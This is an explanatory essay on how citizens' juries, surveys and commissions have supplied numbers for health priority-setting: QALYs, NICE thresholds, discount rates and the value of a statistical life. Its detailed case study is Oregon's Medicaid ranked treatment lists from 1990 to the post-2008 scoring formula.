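# How public deliberation has been used to set numerical priorities in health and safety, and what this suggests for AI

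## How public deliberation works and which numbers health and safety policy needs

In public deliberation, a group of ordinary people hear evidence on a policy question, debate it and report a judgement to whoever will decide. Health and safety agencies have tried it because they have to put numbers on moral questions on which people disagree, such as how much a health service should pay for an extra year of healthy life, how much more that year should count if the patient is very ill, and how much to spend on a road barrier that will probably save one life. The best-known attempt is Oregon's ranking of medical treatments for public funding around 1990. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether new treatments are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS), has put several such questions to a council of citizens. AI developers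 face the same difficulty when they have to state how much risk of harm is tolerable.

Can lay people who have heard evidence and argued with one another produce numbers that a rule can use? They can clearly produce opinions and reasons for them, but a rule must be more exact, so that an official can apply it to a new case without calling the group back.

### How a citizens' jury runs

These groups have many names. FIDE's *Organising a Democratic Lottery*, a recruitment guide, treats "assembly", "jury", "council" and "panel" alike when selecting members. Here, "deliberation body" means any group of members of the public who receive evidence, discuss a policy question and report a judgement.

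The citizens' jury has the most settled form of any kind of public deliberation. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* (Krinks, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) traces it partly to the "planning cells" of 1960s Germany and dates its arrival in the United States to 1974. Organisers usually recruit 12 to 24 people by stratified random sampling, drawing names by lot within groups such as age bands or districts so that the jury roughly resembles the population. People who cannot afford to miss work or cannot leave their children will still drop out, so the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends paying members, covering their expenses and providing care for children and elderly relatives.

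The jurors then meet for three to five days. Witnesses (doctors, officials, economists, sometimes patients) present evidence, and the jurors question them. A facilitator keeps the discussion going and tries to stop a few confident people from dominating it. At the end the jurors either reach a consensus or vote, and a report goes to the relevant authority. A citizens' council works in much the same way, except that the same members meet over a longer period and consider a series of questions.

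Organisers usually give jurors a particular role too. Gavin Mooney, a health economist who had facilitated more health juries in Australia than anyone else, told jurors that they were there as citizens and that the organisers did not want to hear about their families' illnesses. The idea is that people thinking about the whole community will also consider the patients who lose when money moves elsewhere. Krinks and colleagues doubt that people can separate their views as citizens from their personal experience, and they point out that organisers seldom invite patients as witnesses. They also report an older complaint from British patients' groups that a health authority can steer a jury by writing its question and picking its witnesses. This complaint is especially relevant when the answer is a number, because whoever writes the question also chooses the units and the range of possible answers.

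A survey reaches far more people than a jury but does not inform them first. The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that ordinary polls mostly record the public's ignorance, because people will give a view on nearly anything, even if they haven't thought about it. *Harnessing the potential to quantify public preferences for healthcare priorities* (Whitty, Burton and colleagues, 2014) uses this argument in favour of juries but also lists their limitations. Twenty people are too few to be sure that they represent a country, and a jury's recommendations do not normally show how strongly its members prefer one thing to another unless someone adds a separate method to measure this.

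In an open consultation, the agency publishes a proposal and anyone may reply, as when NICE in 2026 invited feedback "from all users and stakeholders" on a change to the way it scores quality of life. This is a good way to catch mistakes and to hear from drug companies and patient groups. But people choose whether to reply, so counting their answers gives no estimate of what the public thinks.

### Principles, orders, weights and limits

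A deliberation body can hand over four rather different things:

- a principle, such as "severity matters";
- an order, such as "a healthy year for a severely ill patient comes before a healthy year for a mildly ill one";
- a weight or exchange rate, such as "a year for the severely ill patient counts 1.5 times as much";
- a limit, such as "pay no more than £30,000 for a year".

Suppose a health service can buy one of two treatments, each costing £300,000 in total. Treatment A gives ten severely ill patients one extra healthy year each, and Treatment B gives fifteen mildly ill patients the same. Everyone on the jury agrees with the principle and the order. Which treatment should the service buy?

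Suppose option A gains 10 years for severely ill patients and option B gains 15 for mildly ill patients. If a year for a severely ill patient counts 1.2 times as much, A scores 12 against B's 15 and the money goes to B. If it counts 1.7 times as much, A scores 17 and gets the money. (NICE currently uses both of these weights, for two grades of severity.) The break-even weight is 1.5, and people can agree that "severity matters" or that "severe comes before mild" without settling whether the weight should be above or below that. If severely ill patients always came first, a single year for one of them would outrank a thousand years for the mildly ill, and few people mean that.

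The jury also leaves open the most the service will pay for a healthy year. A costs £30,000 per healthy year and B costs £20,000. A service that will pay at most £15,000 buys neither, and one that will pay up to £35,000 and has the budget buys both. Both policies are consistent with the jury's principle and ranking. So a jury can agree completely, and for good reasons, and still leave the decision to whoever sets the number afterwards.

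### QALYs, thresholds and what other patients lose

The technical version of the "healthy year" in that example is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is one year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equal. To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the length of time by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A patient who lives five years at quality 0.5 has 2.5 QALYs. A treatment that raises the patient's quality to 0.7 for those five years adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 QALY, and so does one that extends the patient's life by two years at 0.5.

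The quality scores already come from the public. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, which has five levels for each of five areas, such as pain or discomfort, and so allows 3,125 possible descriptions. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains how a "value set" turns each description into a score, based on the judgements of members of the public. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used interviews with a representative sample about 102 of these health states, using a method called time trade-off. In its basic form, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. An answer of five gives that state a score of 0.5. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new scores, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from the ABPI, the British drug industry's association.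 These interviews are a useful benchmark for other methods because they show that ordinary people can supply numbers that an agency then uses every day. However, each person answered a narrowly defined question individually and didn't have to agree with anyone else.

To judge a new treatment, analysts divide its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings compared with existing care. A drug that costs £60,000 more and adds 2 QALYs costs £30,000 per QALY. The agency compares this figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most the health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. NICE's manual for its committees (NICE 2022, updated March 2026) gives a range of £25,000 to £35,000. Below this range, cost is normally no obstacle. Within it, the committee has to point to other considerations, such as how certain the estimate is or how the treatment would affect health inequalities. Above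 it, the case must be stronger still.

The threshold is there to account for opportunity cost, the health that other patients lose when money goes to a new treatment. With a fixed budget, the drug's extra £60,000 has to come from other care. *NICE's new methods* explains that this approach is defended as giving weight to everyone's interests, including those of patients whose care is reduced to pay for the drug. Net health benefit expresses the same comparison in units of health, as the QALYs gained minus the extra cost divided by the threshold. At £25,000 per QALY, the drug gains 2 QALYs and displaces 60,000 ÷ 25,000 = 2.4, a net loss of 0.4. At £35,000, the same drug with the same trial results displaces only about 1.7, a net gain of 0.3.

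This makes the threshold an awkward thing to put to a jury. If it is meant to reflect opportunity cost, it depends largely on how much health the NHS produces with its last few million pounds, which is a fact citizens can't discover by discussion. NICE accepts that opportunity cost is the right basis, but works with a range because it lacks complete information on the costs and QALYs of competing programmes. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* distinguishes a threshold that reflects health opportunity costs from a "policy threshold", which may or may not reflect them. Suppose the NHS can buy a QALY for £15,000 elsewhere. Then for each QALY provided by a drug it accepts at £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose two, however many people approved of the £30,000. Citizens can sensibly judge whether the NHS should pay more for some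 QALYs than for others, and whether such a loss is ever worth accepting.

### Counting the future

A policy's costs often come before its health benefits, so analysts apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits count for less than present ones. At a rate r, a benefit t years away is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of the same benefit today.

If a vaccination costs £15,000 today and gains one QALY in twenty years, a 3.5% discount rate counts that QALY as 0.50, so the cost is about £29,800 per discounted QALY, in the middle of NICE's range. At 1.5%, the QALY counts as 0.74 and the cost falls to about £20,200, well below the range. NICE uses 3.5% as standard. Its committees may consider 1.5% only if a treatment restores people who would otherwise die or live very severely impaired lives to full or nearly full health, and the benefit is likely to last a very long time.

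The 3.5% rate matched the British Treasury's general rate for public projects, but the government cut that general rate to 3% in November 2026 (University of York, 2026). Mark Freeman, an economist at York, co-led the review behind the change. At 3%, the vaccination would cost about £27,100 per QALY.

The discount rate combines ethical choices with a forecast. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among consultants, Matthew Taylor says the rate reflects impatience, expected growth in consumption, and the smaller value of an extra pound to people who are already richer. A jury could reasonably debate impatience, and perhaps the value of an extra pound, but it should not vote on how fast the economy will grow. Taylor's colleague Hayden Holmes questions whether health should be discounted this way at all. People can save and lend money but cannot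 store health for later, and Holmes thinks many would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health in old age. On that view, discounting health at the rate used for money may undervalue prevention.

### Putting a price on small risks

Road and environmental agencies seldom use QALYs. Their usual number is the value of a statistical life, or VSL, which British agencies call the value of a prevented fatality. Imagine a town of 100,000 people in which a new safety measure would cut each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average it prevents one death. If each resident would pay £20 for the cut, the town as a whole would pay £2 million, and that is the VSL:

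£20 ÷ (1/100,000) = £2,000,000

Each person in this story has put a price on a very small change in risk, not on their own life or anyone else's. Multiplying those amounts gives the value of preventing a death, but it also magnifies mistakes. If every resident says £30 instead of £20 because the two feel like much the same amount, the value of preventing a death rises by half.

The VSL and the cost-effectiveness threshold both express a trade-off between money and survival, but they measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. The VSL is based on what people would pay out of their own pockets, so it tends to rise with income, whereas a threshold based on opportunity cost reflects what a fixed public budget is already achieving.

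### Getting a weight out of people

Economists have several ways to turn judgements into weights. Many of them are stated preference surveys, which infer people's values from hypothetical choices.

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features. One option might treat severely ill patients and add two years of life, while the other treats mildly ill patients and adds four. Researchers infer the weights by fitting a statistical model to these choices, without asking respondents to state any weights themselves. The model assumes that each person picks the option with the higher total value, allowing for some random noise. Suppose it gives 0.6 points for severe illness and 0.2 for each added year. Then severity is worth three years of life, and treating the severely ill group scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, against 0.8 for the other group.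 In the usual version of the model, that gap of 0.2 means that about 55% of respondents would choose the severely ill. Whitty and colleagues note as weaknesses that the weights are averages across the sample and that respondents have generally had no chance to deliberate before they choose.

A person trade-off is more direct. An interviewer asks how many mildly ill people the health service would have to cure for that to be as good as curing 100 severely ill people. An answer of 150 gives a severity weight of 1.5, the figure on which the choice between treatments A and B depended. The question suits public policy because it is explicitly about other people. It is also hard to answer, and some respondents refuse to trade, saying that no number would be enough. This leaves the analyst with an infinite weight or a missing answer.

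In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), participants compare criteria instead of patients. They take two criteria at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. If severity is twice as important as health gain, health gain three times as important as time on the waiting list, and severity six times as important as waiting time, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. Real answers are rarely this consistent. If a participant instead says that severity is four times as important as waiting time, that contradicts the other two answers, and the method calculates compromise weights of about 56%, 32% and 12%, along with a measure of the inconsistency. The problem is that participants may mean different things by "twice as important". A choice between two groups of patients is specific, but the importance of severity in general depends on how much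 severity is being compared with how much health gain.

Someone also has to combine the answers, whichever method produced them. If five jurors want severity weights of 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10, the median is 1.5 and the mean is 3.1. Treatment A ties with B if the median is used, but ranks well ahead if the mean is used.

Whitty and colleagues proposed combining the two traditions by giving a citizens' jury a discrete choice experiment before and after its discussions, so that informed people would supply the weights and researchers could see whether deliberation had changed them. They expected the jury's size to be an obstacle. By one rule of thumb, the experiment needs at least 20 respondents, and many researchers want far more, but 20 is already close to the largest jury that Whitty and colleagues would recommend.

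## Oregon's first ranked lists of medical treatments, 1989 to 1994

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme that funds health care for poor people. Later that year a seven-year-old boy named Coby Howard developed leukaemia and needed a bone marrow transplant. He died, and the case drew wide publicity. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) traces the state's ranking of treatments to this case and to John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was also president of the state senate. Kitzhaber had treated people who lost Medicaid coverage and arrived in the emergency room with illnesses that a doctor could have caught earlier.

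A state that wants to spend less on Medicaid can drop people from the programme, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. Kitzhaber thought dropping people was the worst choice, and many doctors were already refusing Medicaid patients because of the low fees. The remaining option was to cover fewer treatments, and a ranked list looked like a way to cut the least useful ones first.

The law that Kitzhaber steered through in 1989 opened Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty level, only 57% of whom had qualified before. A new Health Services Commission would rank treatments, an actuary would estimate their costs, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund. The last rank it paid for was the funding line. Legislators could move the line but not change the order. If money ran short, they had to find more or drop the lowest-ranked treatments, and could not remove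 patients or cut doctors' fees instead.

The governor appointed 11 unpaid commissioners, five of whom were primary care clinicians. The law required them to produce a list running "from the most important to the least important" and to "actively solicit public involvement", but gave little guidance on how to do either.

The most detailed account of Oregon's work on the lists is a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, Terdal (2024) brought that evaluation back to Oregon's legislators, along with the federal government's letter refusing the plan.

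### Hearings, meetings and a telephone survey

The commission first held 12 public hearings between September 1989 and February 1990, at which about 275 people testified. Roughly a third were health care providers and administrators, 125 were consumers, and about 50 represented advocacy groups. The consumers often spoke for a particular service, such as transplants. Most people who testified asked the commission to rank something high, especially preventive care, mental health care, prenatal care and dentistry. Few named anything that should rank low, although a commission with a fixed budget needs that information most.

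The community meetings came closer to deliberation. Oregon Health Decisions, a non-profit group that had run forums on medical ethics since 1983, organised 47 of them in early 1990, with at least one in every county. About 1,000 people came, with between 7 and 132 at each meeting.

At each meeting, participants watched a slide show about the new law and filled in a questionnaire about eight imaginary cases. In one, a pacemaker might make daily life easier for a patient who has had three heart attacks, but it would not improve the general condition of the heart. In another, a heavy user of crack cocaine wants a month in hospital and a year of outpatient treatment. Participants also sorted nine kinds of care into "essential", "very important" and "important", then discussed which values should guide the ranking. The OTA noted that nobody tabulated the results of the sorting exercise, although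 it was the part of the evening most like the commission's own task.

The organisers reported 13 values, including prevention, quality of life, cost-effectiveness, ability to function, equity, benefit to many people and personal responsibility. Participants everywhere agreed that preventive services such as childhood immunisation were essential. Ability to function came up at three quarters of the meetings. Cost-effectiveness was more divisive because some people objected to ranking treatments by cost alone.

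These are principles, and they conflict, so they could not settle the order of treatments by themselves.

The meetings also drew few of the people whose treatment was at stake, despite flyers in English and Spanish and announcements on radio and television. By Bodenheimer's account, two thirds of those attending were health care providers, two thirds were college graduates and only 5% were Medicaid recipients. The OTA put the share of providers at 69%. *The Oregon Plan*, an Australian review by Haas and Hall (1992), found that 56% worked in health care and fewer than 10% had incomes below the poverty level.

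The OTA doubted that a more typical audience would have named different values. This is plausible because the values were so general that few people would reject them. It would be much less plausible if the meetings had set ranks or weights, because nurses, surgeons and uninsured labourers could easily disagree about how much weight to give prevention relative to rescue.

The numbers from the public came from a separate telephone survey. In early 1990, interviewers dialled random phone numbers and interviewed 1,001 Oregon residents for 30 to 40 minutes each. Respondents rated states of health from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). The questions covered six limits on daily life, such as using a wheelchair, and 23 symptoms or problems, such as headaches. The commission had adapted them from the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues developed in California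 in the 1970s.

The commission turned ratings into weights by subtracting each respondent's score for a symptom from their score for the best state of health, dividing by 100 and averaging across the sample. If someone gave 90 to the best state and 72 to trouble talking, each year with trouble talking counted as a loss of 0.18 of a year of full health. Respondents heard no evidence and, like those interviewed for the EQ-5D-5L, answered alone.

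### The cost-utility formula of 1990

The commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, each joining one illness to one treatment for it. The same illness could appear more than once, for instance with medicines in one place and surgery in another. About 50 panels of volunteer clinicians estimated what would happen to typical patients five years later, with and without the treatment. The first list then ordered the pairs by

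cost ÷ (net benefit × duration),

where net benefit is the improvement in the patient's quality score and duration is the number of years it lasts. The result is a cost per QALY, and the cheapest QALYs came first.

The OTA worked one pair through the formula, surgery for chronic infection of the middle ear. The panel's estimates and the survey's weights gave these figures:

| State after five years | Quality score | Without surgery | With surgery |
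| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Limited recreation and trouble learning or thinking | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |

The 0.571 comes from subtracting the survey weights for limited recreation (0.062) and for trouble learning, remembering or thinking (0.367) from 1. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives an average quality of 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, so the net benefit is 0.241. The typical patient was a young child, and the commission assumed a life of 75 years, so the benefit lasted 69 years. At a cost of $1,500,

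$1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69) = $90.20 per QALY.

This result depends heavily on the panel's guess that 15% of untreated children would die within five years. If only 1% would die, as with surgery, and the other 14% would be perfectly healthy, the net benefit would fall to about 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise to about $215.

The duration of the benefit matters as much. If a 60-year-old gained the same 0.241 from a $1,500 operation, the benefit would last only 15 years and each QALY would cost about $415. The commission did not discount future health, which further favored treatments for children. At a 3.5% discount rate, the 69 years would count as about 26, and the ear operation would cost about $240 per QALY.

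The best-known story about this list is that it ranked capping teeth ahead of surgery for appendicitis. The OTA's explanation of the 1990 formula does not use that comparison, so it is safer to treat the story as an illustration of how the formula works than as a record of two ranks. The formula could produce that order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cap costs $40 and raises quality by 0.1 for four years, which comes to $100 per QALY. An appendectomy costs $6,000 and raises quality by 0.95 for 50 years, or about $126 per QALY. One appendectomy produces more than a hundred times as much health as one cap, but the cap ranks higher because the same $6,000 would buy 150 caps, which together produce more health than the operation.

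The arithmetic here is correct. Hadorn cites the standard economic defence in *Oregon priority setting process*, that funding treatments in order of cost per unit of benefit yields the most health a budget can buy. Haas and Hall explain that such a list causes confusion because a high place on it means that a treatment provides more extra health per dollar, not that it saves more lives or relieves more illness than those below it. Oregon's law, however, had called for a list in order of importance, and doctors and patients read it that way.

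Other oddities did come from faulty inputs. Some of the survey's weights are hard to believe. Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea took 0.370 off the value of a year of life, almost the same as a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372). Headaches or dizziness took off 0.305, but losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma took off only 0.114.

The low weight for unconsciousness probably comes from the way the survey asked about it. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA's evaluation, explains that respondents rated a person in a hospital or nursing home who was confined to a bed or wheelchair, needed help to eat and also lost consciousness. They then rated the same person without the loss of consciousness, and the weight was the difference between the two ratings. Losing consciousness may not seem to make life much worse for someone already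 in that condition. The commission then applied the weight to patients who were otherwise well.

The clinicians' estimates caused further trouble because panels judged outcomes five years after treatment. A sprained ankle heals by then with or without treatment, so relieving weeks of pain counted as no benefit. Costs were also rough, because the commission placed each condition-treatment pair in one of 14 cost ranges and used the midpoint.

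The OTA reports that the commission released this list in May 1990 and then rejected it. Haas and Hall date the release to September and mention widespread criticism. The Oregon Health Authority says only that the results were "unsatisfactory" in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*.

### Categories and reordering by hand

The commissioners began the second list, which went to the legislature in May 1991, by sorting all 709 pairs into 17 categories and ranking the categories. Treatment that prevents death and leads to full recovery came first; the OTA's example was appendectomy for appendicitis. Maternity care came second, and treatment that prevents death without full recovery came third. Infertility services were fifteenth, and treatments that bring little or no improvement in quality of life were last.

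To rank the categories, each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person at risk of needing it, and whether it belonged in a basic package of care. The commissioners then compared and discussed their scores, and could revise them. Finally they met and moved some categories by agreement. The community meetings had most influence at this stage. The OTA judged that the order reflected what people had said at those meetings, since care for mothers and children, prevention and dentistry ranked well. But the commissioners decided to put maternity care second and preventive care for children fourth.

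Within each category, the commissioners ranked pairs by net benefit, using the clinicians' probabilities and the survey's weights. The calculation no longer included cost, although cost-effectiveness was one of the 13 values from the meetings. The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved any pair that looked out of place. Each doctor on the commission reviewed about 200 pairs, and the group decided on the moves by consensus, considering public health, cost and community values.

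| Step | Source of the judgement | What it supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking the 17 categories | Commissioners' scores, informed by the meetings and hearings | An order of broad kinds of care |
| Ranking pairs within a category | Clinicians' estimates and the telephone survey | A net benefit for each pair |
| Line-by-line review | Commissioners' own judgement | A revised order |
| Drawing the funding line | Legislature, using an actuary's costs | A limit |

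The ear infection shows how much discretion was involved. The commission's rule treated a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients died. The panel had put deaths from untreated ear infection at 15%, yet the surgery ended up among treatments for "chronic nonfatal" conditions, at a final rank of 355. Medicines for the same infection ranked 598 before the line-by-line review, too low for the state to cover, and the commissioners raised them to 397. This made sense because doctors normally try medicines before they operate. The commissioners missed a similar case among tendon disorders, where the plan would have paid for surgery at rank 493 but not for medicines at rank 642.

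Commission staff thought the final review had moved about a quarter of the pairs. The OTA compared the rankings before and after the review for the 660 pairs with usable data and found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. Very expensive treatments tended to fall. Of 25 pairs costing $100,000 or more, 15 dropped at least 100 places. Cost therefore affected the ranking again at this stage, though no formula set its weight.

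The category of a condition-treatment pair correlated strongly with its final place on the list (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match), while net benefit alone had a correlation of 0.47. The survey and the clinicians' estimates took the most work to collect but affected the ranking less than the commissioners' broad categories and individual corrections. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that another group following the same procedure would probably not reproduce the list.

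The legislature funded the list through line 587. This followed the commission's advice to fund "essential" care and most "very important" care, although it left out eight of the 366 pairs in the essential categories. The reordering had a modest effect on coverage, moving 30 pairs above this line and 30 below it. If the money had run out at line 500, the same reordering would have changed the coverage of 102 pairs.

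### The federal refusal of August 1992

Oregon needed the federal government's permission to run Medicaid this way. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, refused it, saying the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had come into force the month before. His department said Oregon had based the list in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than anyone else's.

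The department objected mainly to the telephone survey. It argued that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one, so the survey had quantified stereotypes. The OTA's data partly support this. Respondents who had experienced a condition rated it more favourably than others did for 12 conditions, including using a walker or wheelchair.

Two tests examined how much this affected the list. The department cited Oregon's own test, which replaced every survey value with a constant 0.5. More than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161. The OTA ran a narrower test, using the ratings of people who had experienced each condition and looking at the order before the commissioners' final review. Only 45 pairs moved ten places or more, and six changed coverage, three in each direction. The bias was real, but it did not change most coverage decisions. Sullivan's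 objection did not depend on a large effect, because the law forbade the premise itself.

In its refusal, the department also objected to two of the 13 values from the community meetings, "quality of life" and "ability to function", which the commissioners had used when they adjusted the list by hand. Citizens had endorsed these values openly and widely, but their support could not make them lawful. The department told Oregon to redo the rankings without them, because both favour patients whom treatment can restore to independence.

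The list placed a liver transplant for cirrhosis caused by alcohol at 690, which meant no coverage, and one for other cirrhosis at 366, although the OTA found that the two had similar success rates. Ranking by category and net benefit had put the alcoholic patients' transplant at 263, so the commissioners had moved it down more than 400 places. This fits another value from the meetings, personal responsibility, since some participants wanted illnesses linked to alcohol and drugs to have low priority. The department objected because it treated alcoholism as a disability. It suggested that Oregon could instead require evidence that a patient had enough support to stay in rehabilitation, as Medicare, the federal programme for older people, did.

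In the survey's defense, its ratings were the best-tested of the subjective inputs. They could be checked for contradictions and compared with earlier results, which nobody could do with the commissioners' reasons for moving a transplant 400 places. The OTA found that 38% of respondents had given at least one inconsistent answer, such as rating using a wheelchair as worse than using a wheelchair and also needing help to eat. Yet the weights from consistent and inconsistent respondents correlated at 0.98, and more than half the comparable weights were within 20% of those Kaplan's team had found in California some 15 years earlier.

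But stable answers can still be biased, and agreement between Oregon and California does not show that either sample understood life in a wheelchair. The wheelchair questions were among the few on which the two surveys disagreed sharply. Using a wheelchair under your own control lowered the score by 0.373 in Oregon and 0.060 in California, a difference due partly to how Oregon had grouped its questions.

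The commission kept all 1,001 respondents, including those who gave inconsistent answers. Removing them would have cut the sample to 620 and made it less representative of the people who depended on Medicaid, because half of the respondents at or below the poverty level gave inconsistent answers, compared with 37% of those with higher incomes.

Politics may also have played a part in the refusal. Bodenheimer calls the disability argument "somewhat questionable" and reports that some Oregonians suspected that President George Bush did not want to be known as the "rationing president" in an election year. Sullivan's explanation was that Oregon would certainly have been sued if the department had approved the plan.

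### The 1993 list and the start of the plan

The commission rebuilt the list without the survey's ratings. It compared the chances of death or disability with and without each treatment and again applied its own judgement. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items still ranked almost where they had before. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993. When it began on 1 February 1994, the state funded 565 of 696 pairs. Oregon went on revising the list, adopted a new scoring formula in 2008 and has since moved to end the funding line.

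Oregon dropped the public's numerical ratings, the only weights that ordinary Oregonians had supplied, before the plan treated its first patient. This changed the order of the list little, which suggests that the order had depended mainly on the commissioners' judgement.

### Why the first list failed

*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) examines whether cost-effectiveness was the wrong basis for a list or Oregon had measured it badly. It compares the four lists with published economic studies and with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data, using rank correlations. These run from +1 for identical orders, through 0 for unrelated orders, to −1 when one order reverses the other.

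| List | Match with published studies | Match with Oregon's own data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | −0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | −0.03 |

The commission applied its formula faithfully in 1990 (+0.99), but the resulting order had essentially no relation to what economists had found elsewhere (−0.08). The 1991 list fits the published studies better, even though the commission had stopped ranking by cost per QALY.

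This is good evidence that Oregon's data were poor, and the OTA's medical reviewers reached a similar view. For 22 of the 35 pairs they sampled, they found the net benefit hard to justify from published research. The errors went in both directions, so no simple correction would have fixed them. But the mismatch may also arise partly because Oregon compared each treatment with doing nothing, whereas economic studies often compare it with the next best care. A treatment that looks like good value on the first comparison can look like poor value on the second.

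The rival explanation is that the formula left out people's urge to rescue an identifiable person in danger. Hadorn argued this in a 1991 article subtitled "Cost-effectiveness meets the Rule of Rescue", which Haas and Hall cite. On this view, more accurate data might have separated tooth caps from appendectomies, but the formula would still have let enough small benefits outrank saving a life, and people would have objected to the next example.

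The 1991 list supports this explanation. Treatments that prevent death ranked first, third and fifth among the 17 categories, even though preventing death does not always produce a large net benefit. If an untreated illness kills 5% of patients and the rest recover fully, a perfect cure has a net benefit of only 0.05. The commissioners' categories could place such a cure near the top, while ranking by net benefit alone would have placed it near the bottom.

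*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) offers a related explanation for the first list's failure, which its subtitle calls partial. People's ratings of how bad a condition would be for themselves do not match their choices between groups of patients. The Oregon survey asked respondents to imagine having each problem, but did not ask how many people with headaches the state should treat before saving one person from dying. Person trade-off questions ask this directly, but according to the study, the answers it collected to such questions were not consistent enough for the method to replace the established ones.

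Rescue does not explain everything the commissioners did, however. In their line-by-line review, they raised treatments for acne, gout and head lice above the funding line. They moved a bone marrow transplant for one group of cancer patients down from 329 to 691, and also lowered the liver transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis. Much of their review corrected the ranks of treatments that they thought did not work or that the categories had misplaced.

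Both explanations are partly right. Bad data explain why particular treatments ranked where they did, but not why the commission gave up ranking by cost per QALY, since it could have collected better figures and tried again. The more convincing explanation for that decision is that the formula ranked treatments by efficiency, while the law called for a ranking by importance and most people reading the list expected one.

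The urge to rescue patients also affected decisions after the plan began. By 1997, 87% of the plan's patients belonged to managed-care plans, which received a fixed payment for each member. The state had reduced those payments by about 10% to reflect the treatments below the line, but managed-care plans could still provide those treatments at their own expense. Bodenheimer describes one that approved high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, a $75,000 treatment of unproven value that the list did not cover.

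## Oregon's scoring formula since 2008 and the end of its coverage line

For almost 14 years the Oregon Health Plan used lists that its commissioners had ordered largely by hand. They overrode more than 70% of rankings under the old method, according to *Prioritization Methodology* from the Oregon Health Authority, the state agency that runs Medicaid. The share fell below 5% after they switched to a scoring formula on 1 January 2008. They also wanted the new method to favour prevention and the steady management of chronic illness, which can spare patients more expensive treatment later.

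### The nine categories and the formula

The commission first puts each condition-treatment pair into one of nine categories, each with its own weight.

| Rank | Category | Weight | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Maternity and newborn care | 100 | Prenatal care |
| 2 | Prevention and early screening | 95 | Immunisation |
| 3 | Chronic disease management | 75 | Medicines for diabetes |
| 4 | Reproductive services | 70 | Contraception |
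| 5 | Comfort care for the dying | 65 | Hospice care |
| 6 | Fatal conditions, treated to modify or cure the disease | 40 | Appendectomy |
| 7 | Nonfatal conditions, treated to modify or cure the disease | 20 | Setting a closed fracture |
| 8 | Conditions that clear up without treatment | 5 | Medicine for nappy rash |
| 9 | Care with little or no effect | 1 | Medicine for viral warts |

The commissioners then score the pair on its impact:

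- healthy life (0 to 10), the benefit to the patient compared with no treatment, after allowing for harms;
- suffering (0 to 5), including the strain on the patient's family;
- effects on other people (0 to 5), such as the spread of untreated tuberculosis;
- vulnerability of the patients (0 to 5);
- prevention of complications other than death (0 to 5), in categories 6 and 7 only.

They add these scores together and multiply the total by the category weight, by the effectiveness of the treatment (0 to 5) and by the need for medical services (0 to 1), which is the proportion of the time that a patient with the diagnosis will require them:

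score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need

Cost dominated the 1990 formula, but in the formula used since 2008 it only breaks ties. The authority gives one example from near the top of the list and one from near the bottom.

| | Schizophrenia | Grade 1 sprain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category weight | 75 | 5 |
| Healthy life | 8 | 1 |
| Suffering | 4 | 1 |
| Effects on other people | 4 | 0 |
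| Vulnerability | 0 | 0 |
| Total impact | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 2 |
| Need | 1 | 0.1 |
| Score | 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600 | 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2 |

Schizophrenia scores 1,800 times as high as the sprain. The category weight accounts for a factor of 15, total impact for 8, effectiveness for 1.5 and need for 10.

The category's weight multiplies everything else, so the choice of category can matter more than any single score. A treatment for a nonfatal condition can score at most 20 × 30 × 5 × 1 = 3,000, so it cannot rank above schizophrenia unless the commissioners move it by hand. Some illnesses could plausibly fit more than one category. The commission counts a single episode of major depression as a fatal condition, with a weight of 40, while chronic diseases get 75.

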